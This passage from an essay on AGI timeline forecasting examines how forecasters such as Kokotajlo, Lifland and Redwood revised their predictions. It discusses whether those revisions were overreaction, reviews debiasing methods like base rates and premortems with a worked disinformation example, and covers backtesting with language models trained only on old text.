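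Newspapers made the swings look bigger than they were. In early 2026, several reported that Kokotajlo had pushed back his forecast from 2027. Most were comparing the year the group had considered the single most likely in April 2025 with the output of its new forecasting model, which then defaulted to Lifland's settings. Kokotajlo's own median in April 2025 was already 2028.

Lifland's median forecast for AGI moved from 2060 in 2021 to 2031 in April 2025, then to 2035 by that November. He explained a change in July 2022 by citing his bad forecasts of two AI tests. He writes that he has forgotten exactly why he changed his median twice in 2024, though the second change came partly from spending time around people who expected AGI sooner. Forecasters are probably swayed by the people around them, rather than by news or arguments, more often than their published reasons suggest.

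Forecasters at other organizations revised their forecasts at about the same times. At the beginning of 2025, Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, put the chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 at about 25%. Its *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) lowered the estimate to about 15%. Time horizons had been growing faster than in previous years, but the author had thought there was a fair chance of much faster growth, and GPT-5 had brought no big jump. A reader asked whether this was reading too much into one release, since OpenAI might have wanted a cheap model more than an impressive one.

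Early the next year, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) raised the figure to about 26%. (The headline number, a bit under 30%, was for a slightly easier milestone, according to a footnote.) Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2 had surprised the author, but not enough to change the forecast much. Opus 4.6 then surprised the author again, and seeing AI complete software projects that would take a person months also contributed to the increase. The author called the guesses "pretty reflectively unstable" and had changed them noticeably that same week just by thinking more.

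The research group AI Impacts has surveyed much larger numbers of AI researchers. In 2022, before ChatGPT, their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2060. In late 2023, when 2,778 researchers took part, the date was 2047. This 13-year shift could be a strong reaction to ChatGPT, but it is hard to interpret because the forecasts depend so heavily on wording. When the 2023 survey asked about every human *job* instead of every task, the date was 2116, 69 years later. The surveys also combined different people's answers, so they don't show how far any one person's view moved.

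### Overreaction or learning

The last two years of Kokotajlo's table support the case for overreaction. His dates moved later when new models disappointed people and earlier when they impressed people, and by November 2026 he was back at 2027, where he had been in January 2025. Redwood's estimate went from 25% to 15% and back to 26%. Someone who ignored everything published between those dates would have ended up with almost the same forecasts.

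Many other forecasters reversed their views in the same way. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) recalls that its host recorded a video on why experts' timelines had lengthened, but by the time he published it, opinion had shifted toward shorter ones. These forecasters read the same news and talk to one another, so their reversals are not independent pieces of evidence.

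But the biggest revision in the table has not reversed. In 2020 and 2021 Kokotajlo moved his median about 20 years earlier, probably because of GPT-3. Now that AI is speeding up AI research, a median of 2029 looks much more sensible than one of 2050, though at the time the change might have looked like an overreaction to one exciting product. If he had discounted the news on principle, he would have underestimated recent progress, as Todd found most forecasters did.

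Kokotajlo's revisions also change direction less often than constant overreaction would suggest. Of the 11 moves in the table, the first four are toward earlier dates, the next four toward later ones, and the last three toward earlier ones again. If each move were equally likely to go either way, there would be about five changes of direction instead of two. Long runs in one direction suggest underreaction more than overreaction, because a forecaster who underreacts takes several steps to reach a conclusion the evidence already supported.

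Even that is unreliable, because a forecaster's median date can move without any mistake. Someone who gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving each year has a median nearly seven years away. If a year passes without AGI, the median is still nearly seven years away, so the date has moved a year later. Some of the lengthening of timelines in 2025 may have happened this way, but a shift of about a year and a half between February and August was too fast for this to explain all of it.

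The November 2026 revision deserves more suspicion than the one in 2020 because it depends heavily on METR's uncertain estimate. Lifland and colleagues had thought such a large speedup very unlikely, so either their forecast was badly wrong or the measurement is. Simple extrapolations of several trends also support the revision, giving dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. But when they kept only the runs of their forecasting model that matched the new estimate, the median date for replacing human researchers moved to February 2027, three months away. If METR's next report puts the speedup much lower and Lifland and colleagues move their dates later again, that would be better evidence of overreaction than anything in the table so far.

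### What the outcomes would add

The slope of errors on revisions can't yet be calculated for AGI forecasts, because there are no errors until AGI arrives or a deadline passes. Comparing movement with the fall in uncertainty doesn't strictly require outcomes, but it does require probabilities for a fixed event. Augenblick and Rabin show that any amount of movement in a series of expected values, such as expected dates, could be rational unless the forecaster also reports how uncertain each one is. The same problem applies to medians, so most of Kokotajlo's table can't be tested this way.

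Redwood's three estimates can be tested this way because they are probabilities of nearly the same event. Their total movement is 0.10² + 0.11², or about 0.022, while uncertainty rose slightly, from 0.188 to 0.192. The estimates have therefore moved too much so far, as in the invented series. If the estimate stays at 26% until the deadline and AI research is not yet automated, the final step to zero will bring the total movement to about 0.09, less than half the initial uncertainty, and Redwood's forecasts will look rather steady. If automation has happened by then, the total will be 0.57, three times the initial uncertainty, and the same forecasts will look volatile.

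Including outcomes can change the result of a test even when there is plenty of data. Augenblick and Rabin found 20% excess movement in geopolitical forecasts after adding the final result to each one. Without the results, the excess would be about 32%, based on their numbers. Outcomes are also needed to catch a forecaster who misunderstands AI completely but revises in an orderly way, because that forecaster will pass a test based on movement until events contradict the forecasts.

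Forecasts of when AGI will arrive can be checked against only one result. If AGI arrives in 2027, everyone who moved their forecasts to 2030 in late 2025 will have been wrong in the same direction. A fair test needs dozens of separate errors, which could come from forecasts of things that happen more often, such as quarterly revenue, benchmark scores and the length of tasks AI can finish.

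## Practices that could reduce the distortion

Knowing about recency anchoring isn't enough to prevent it. The students whom Lichtenstein and colleagues warned about memory and publicity did no better than students who weren't warned. In experiments, giving people a specific exercise has worked better, such as looking up a base rate (how often similar events have happened before) or imagining that a plan has failed. Other practices seem well suited to AI scenarios, but nobody has tested them.

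### Forty-five minutes of training

The best evidence comes from the Good Judgment Project, which competed in a forecasting tournament sponsored by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports on the project's first two years. Volunteers gave probabilities for 199 questions, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before January 1, 2012. In the first year, the researchers randomly assigned people to no training or to a module of about 45 minutes on either probability or scenarios.

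The probability module taught people to find a reference class, a set of similar past cases, and consider its base rate. One question asked whether a clash involving government forces would kill a civilian in the South or East China Sea in the last four months of 2011. Such clashes had happened in about 20% of four-month periods, so 20% was a sensible starting estimate. This should counter recency anchoring because the estimate starts from many past periods instead of the latest headline.

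The project graded forecasts with Brier scores, which add up the squared gaps between the probabilities and what happened. Zero is perfect, 2 is the worst possible, and someone who always says 50% on yes-or-no questions gets 0.50. These are the first-year averages for people who worked alone, on questions that stayed open for at least a month:

| Training | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
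|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Scenarios | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| Probability | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.29 |

Probability training takes less than an hour, and its gains are modest. Over the tournament's four years, it improved scores by 6 to 12%. In the fourth year, forecasts that people explained with comparison classes were more accurate than those they explained without any of the principles they had learned. This is only a correlation, and people may have used comparison classes on the easier questions.

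The experiment measured accuracy in general, not overreaction to news. Its questions stayed open for an average of 102 days and at most 418. The experiment is good evidence for using base rates in a forecast about next spring, but much weaker evidence for using them in a scenario that ends in 2035.

A forecaster who relies on base rates can also look foolish when an unlikely event happens. On December 11, 2011, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. The best forecasters had first put the chance of such an event at about 20%, then lowered it as the weeks passed. Trained teams had an average Brier score (lower is better) of 1.44, worse than the 1.31 of untrained people working alone. But one surprise doesn't discredit the method. Someone who gives a 20% chance to events that happen 20% of the time will score 1.28 on one question in five and 0.08 on the rest,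 for an average of 0.32.

### Arguing with the first answer

In two experiments, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984, *Considering the opposite*) found that getting people to consider the opposite possibility reduced their bias more than telling them to be as fair and unbiased as possible. One experiment studied how people judge new evidence about a social issue, and the other studied how they test their impressions of someone's personality.

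A scenario author could use this exercise after a successful AI cyberattack by taking a minute to ask, "If the same attack had failed, how far would I have lowered my forecast?" Authors who would have barely changed their forecast after a failure probably shouldn't revise it much after a success. However, the experiment on social issues studied people who judged new evidence to suit their existing beliefs, which is nearly the reverse of recency anchoring. The exercise plausibly also works on people who give new evidence too much weight, but the two experiments don't show this.

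Another exercise is the premortem, in which people imagine that a plan has already failed and list the reasons. The psychologist Gary Klein popularized it in his 2007 Harvard Business Review article, *Performing a Project Premortem*. He cites a 1989 experiment by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington as showing that imagining an outcome has already happened makes people 30% better at identifying the correct reasons for it.

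Collins's *The premortem* points out an important error in how that figure is often quoted. People in the 1989 experiment who imagined that an event had definitely happened gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who considered that it might happen, but the researchers did not assess whether the reasons were any good.

Later experiments that Collins describes measured more than the number of reasons. In one, 178 students evaluated a plan for an H1N1 flu lockdown. Those who imagined that it had failed lost about twice as much confidence in it as those who listed pros and cons. When they then thought of solutions, they regained more confidence than any other group, which could mean that they had improved the plan or had reassured themselves too easily.

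In the other experiment, 101 program managers and engineers, working in small teams, had 45 minutes to plan how to add a new fuse to a torpedo. A panel of senior faculty scored their work. The teams that used a premortem found more risks that were both creative and plausible than the teams that brainstormed, and were better at finding the risks that the real project behind the exercise had missed. *Premortem light* tested a shorter version on teams that used it for half of their challenges and their usual method for the rest. The teams made better plans and fewer errors with it, and took no longer overall.

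All of these experiments were about plans rather than forecasts of world events, but the exercise is easy to adapt. The author imagines that it is 2031 and everyone agrees the scenario has dated badly, then explains why. The main danger is that the author will choose a flattering explanation. Gandhi (2021), in *Problems with Premortems*, found that the exercise reduced overconfidence but made people more likely to blame their imagined failures on things like the weather and bad luck. For Kokotajlo's 2021 essay, "I assumed that technology companies would keep the politics they had in 2021" would have been a more useful explanation than the flattering "nobody could have known that Musk would buy Twitter".

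### Replacing the rival

Before writing a scenario, an author can state its argument in a sentence or two without proper nouns, then put in a different rival, technology or incident and see whether the argument still makes sense. I know of no experiment that has tested this practice, but past scenarios show what it might catch.

Cade's argument from 1966, that some nation will hand power to a superior machine and the others will have to follow, works with any set of rivals. The WannaLaugh story from 2018 does much worse. If its authors had replaced WannaCry with a different recent attack, such as the one in February 2016 that led a Los Angeles hospital to pay about $17,000, the victims would have become organizations with money, which is where ransomware was heading. (It is easier to pick the right substitute in hindsight.)

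The State of AI Report lists choosing "the right trend and the wrong protagonist" as one of three common faults in its failed predictions. Scenario writers should change the protagonist early, because the change takes a lot of rewriting once other chapters depend on the original choice. *AI 2027* kept OpenBrain's big lead for that reason.

An author can go further and write several complete scenarios with different rivals and technologies. That multiplies the work, and readers may remember only the most exciting one. It can also distort the author's judgment. Experiments by Philip Tetlock, who later helped lead the Good Judgment Project, found that experts who imagined many futures in detail could end up giving them probabilities that added up to more than 100%. A simple safeguard is to include a large entry for "something else" and make all the probabilities add up to 100%.

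The Good Judgment Project came closest to testing scenario planning with its scenario training module, which taught people to think of new futures, consider more possibilities and use decision trees, and warned them against predicting too much change. People who took it made better forecasts than untrained people but worse ones than people with probability training. When the team later counted only people who had answered more than 30 questions, the two kinds of training worked about equally well. Participants were giving probabilities for short-term questions, so the result is weak evidence about whether writing a long story makes its author more or less biased.

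### Dated reasons and fixed rules

Authors could also log when and why they added each element of a scenario. They might include something because the evidence supports it, because the plot needs it or because readers will recognize it. All three reasons are legitimate, but only the first should affect a forecast. A log written at the time would help distinguish honest overweighting of the news from deliberate choices about presentation. It would also help authors remember their reasoning; Lifland has forgotten exactly why he changed his AGI median twice in 2024. Keeping the log would be somewhat tedious, and it could embarrass the author if anyone else read it.

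If the log contains numbers, the author can eventually use it to correct future revisions. Suppose that, over several dozen forecasts with known outcomes, the slope of errors on revisions is −0.5. The next time the author wants to move a forecast by 20 points, 10 would be a better guess. With only a few outcomes, the slope would be mostly noise.

The rules for grading predictions should be final before anyone knows the results. The State of AI Report specifies an event, a threshold and a deadline for each prediction, never edits the wording afterward, and publishes a reason for every verdict. Its authors still grade their own predictions, but readers can check the grades.

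*Time preference effects in forecasting* (Hoga and Lehmann, 2026) also shows that grading a forecast as soon as the event happens rewards people for exaggerating the chance that it happens early. Suppose a forecaster believes there is a 40% chance that AI will automate AI research by the end of 2030, including a 20% chance by the end of 2028. The forecast is graded early if this happens by the end of 2028, and in 2030 otherwise. If an early grade matters 50% more to the forecaster than a late one, the forecast with the best expected score is (0.40 + 0.20 × 0.5) / (1 + 0.20 × 0.5), or about 45%, rather than 40%.

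Hoga and Lehmann found strong evidence in tournament data that real forecasters respond to this incentive. In a related problem they describe, disasters draw attention to the people who predicted them, so someone who always predicts calamity will sometimes look brilliant. Scenario authors can reduce both problems by including questions with scheduled answers, such as a company's revenue in a particular quarter, and grading everything on dates announced in advance.

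It is less clear whether forecasters should wait before revising after a dramatic event. Waiting gives them time to learn whether the event was typical, and the sales analysts whom Larsen-Hallock and colleagues studied overreacted to extreme news. But in the Good Judgment Project, too little revision was a bigger problem. People who said 100% in the first fifth of the time a question was open were right only about 70% of the time, and Mellers and colleagues attribute this to a lack of updating. Superforecasters averaged 7.8 predictions per question, compared with 1.6 for members of ordinary teams.

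As a compromise, an author can revise a scenario's numerical estimate immediately but wait three months before revising its narrative. The log then contains both a first reaction and a considered one, so the author can see how often the second reverses the first. Three months is a long time in AI, so anyone making decisions based on the scenario in the meantime should use the provisional estimate.

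### A fake video, revised

Suppose an author drafts the following in December 2026. In October 2028, a Russian group releases a fake video accusing a presidential candidate of a crime. Chatbots repeat the accusation to millions of voters, and the candidate loses because of it. The author gives this a 30% chance. (All the probabilities in this example are invented.)

The reason recorded in the log is the video about James Talarico that circulated two weeks before the 2026 midterms. That incident is good evidence that chatbots will sometimes repeat a new lie before anyone has published a rebuttal, but not that the lie changes who wins.

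With the proper nouns removed, the argument is that someone plants a false story and chatbots spread it before anyone has checked it. Replacing Russia with Iran, an American campaign or a teenager doesn't change this argument. Replacing the election with a bank reveals a more worrying case that the first draft missed. Customers who hear that their bank is failing can withdraw their money within minutes, while voters may have days to hear a correction.

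The author next estimates the base rate. No late, fabricated accusation is known to have decided any of the 20 US presidential elections from 1948 to 2024. That doesn't make the chance zero, so the author uses a common rule for small samples, which adds one success and one failure to the record and gives 1/22, or about 5%. The author raises this to 7% because fakes are now cheaper to make and chatbots are new, but goes no higher because few people ask chatbots about elections.

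The author then considers the opposite result. If the chatbots had correctly called the Talarico video a fake, the author would have lowered the 30% estimate only slightly, so the actual result shouldn't have raised it much. For the premortem, the author imagines that it is December 2028 and the passage looks silly, perhaps because AI companies had taught chatbots to be careful with new accusations, the lie came from a domestic group, or the candidate won anyway.

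| Part | First draft | Reason in the log | Revised draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Culprit | Russia | The Talarico video | A different culprit in each version |
| Target | A presidential election | The 2026 midterms | An election in one version, a bank in another |
| Route | Chatbots repeat a new lie | They did so in October 2026 | Kept, with an 80% chance for the 2028 election |
| Result | The candidate loses | The plot needed it | A separate claim, with a 7% chance |

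The author also writes a grading rule. The claim about chatbots counts as right if, by election day on November 7, 2028, at least one of the three most-used chatbots has repeated a fabricated accusation against a presidential nominee, and two fact-checking organizations have documented it. The author adds a note in the log to revisit the passage in March 2027, when there may be research on whether the Talarico video changed anyone's mind.

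The original 30% estimate combined a likely event with an unlikely consequence. Separating them makes the scenario less exciting but more useful to a company that runs a chatbot.

### Which history to use

One objection to relying on long history is that it would have made recent AI forecasts worse. Bostrom had six decades of premature AI predictions in mind, and they seem to have made him too cautious. Superforecasters, who are presumably good with base rates, underestimated AI progress more than experts did.

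Forecasters who treat "predictions about AI usually fail" as the only relevant base rate make a serious mistake, because they consider only what people said about AI. They leave out measurements of AI itself, such as computing power, test scores and revenue, which pointed to fast progress. The Good Judgment Project's probability module covered both kinds of history, teaching people to use reference classes and also to extrapolate over time when forecasting a continuous quantity.

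It makes sense to treat technical trends and political details differently. For a regularly measured quantity, a scenario writer can start with the whole trend and then decide how much weight to give any recent change of pace. Base rates and substitutions are safer for details such as the name of the rival, the winner of an election or the content of a law.

The State of AI Report offers some support for this. With half credit for partial successes, its predictions from 2018 to 2024 scored 75% on industry and 63% on research, but only 38% on geopolitics. However, only four predictions were about geopolitics, and the six on policy scored 67%, so politics wasn't always harder to predict. Hardware, which sounds technical, scored 44%. According to the report, its weak spot was usually specific transactions, such as mergers of chip companies that never went through. Whether a subject is technical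 or political may matter less than whether it changes gradually or depends on a decision that a few people can make quickly.

Even a well-measured trend can stop, as Toffler's trend in travel speeds did, and the choice of starting point can change the answer. If Todd had followed the practices above in early 2025, he would have had to write down how likely he thought AI's faster pace was to last, but he still would not have known whether it would.

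### Asking a model from 1930

Researchers could compare these methods using a language model trained only on text from 2000 or earlier, which might be a useful substitute for a forecaster working then. An ordinary model is unsuitable because its training data covers later events. If someone asks it whether a country will enter a recession by the end of 2023, it may simply reproduce the answer from that data. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) explains that this makes a model's errors look smaller than they would be if it had to forecast without the answer.

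Telling a model to ignore what it knows doesn't solve the problem. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) cites a finding that a model given this instruction is still 52% short of true ignorance. Using only questions about events after the model's stated cutoff is better, but *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that a model's knowledge can extend a few months past that date, so the model's release date is a safer limit.

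Some researchers have trained models only on old text. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a model trained on English text from before 1931. They gave it short descriptions of nearly 5,000 historical events and measured how improbable the wording was under the model. Improbability rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then leveled off. According to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930*, talkie rates a second world war as unlikely and describes 2026 as a world of steamships, railroads and penny novels. This looks like an extreme case of projecting the present onto the future, though it may partly reflect the limits of a fairly small model.

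Information from later years can leak into these models too. An early version of talkie contained facts about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the New Deal, and the current one contains facts about the United Nations and the division of Germany. Such information can come from modern introductions or footnotes in old books, or from documents that are misdated. Levine and colleagues also found that modern software for transcribing scanned pages sometimes inserts modern facts.

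Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, went to greater lengths to prevent this. They removed library stamps, catalog numbers and web addresses from their texts. They taught the model to answer questions using answers built from words in pre-1913 documents, because answers from a modern chatbot would have brought in modern ideas. They then tested several models on 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. Models trained on old text were worse at predicting text about events after their cutoffs, while a modern model's performance stayed fairly flat across the period. Restricting the training text also made the 1913 model less capable. It got 43% right on an easy set of school science questions, against 77% for a smaller modern model.

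Models with more recent cutoffs may be more useful for testing forecasting methods. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) describes yearly models that forecast financial returns without using later data. In *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models*, He, Lv and colleagues (2025) built models that can follow instructions. They treat the models' accuracy as a conservative lower bound on what a forecaster could have achieved at the time.

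These projects measure how well a model anticipates events or prices, not whether base rates work better than headlines. A direct test would ask models with training cutoffs in each year from 2000 to 2021 about the five years after their cutoff. Each model would answer the same questions three times, starting once from base rates, once from the past year's news and once from measured trends. That would give 22 starting years instead of one, although neighboring years would share many surprises. If later information leaked into the training data, the results could still favor whichever instructions happened to bring it into the model's answers. A method that helps a small language model also might not help a person.
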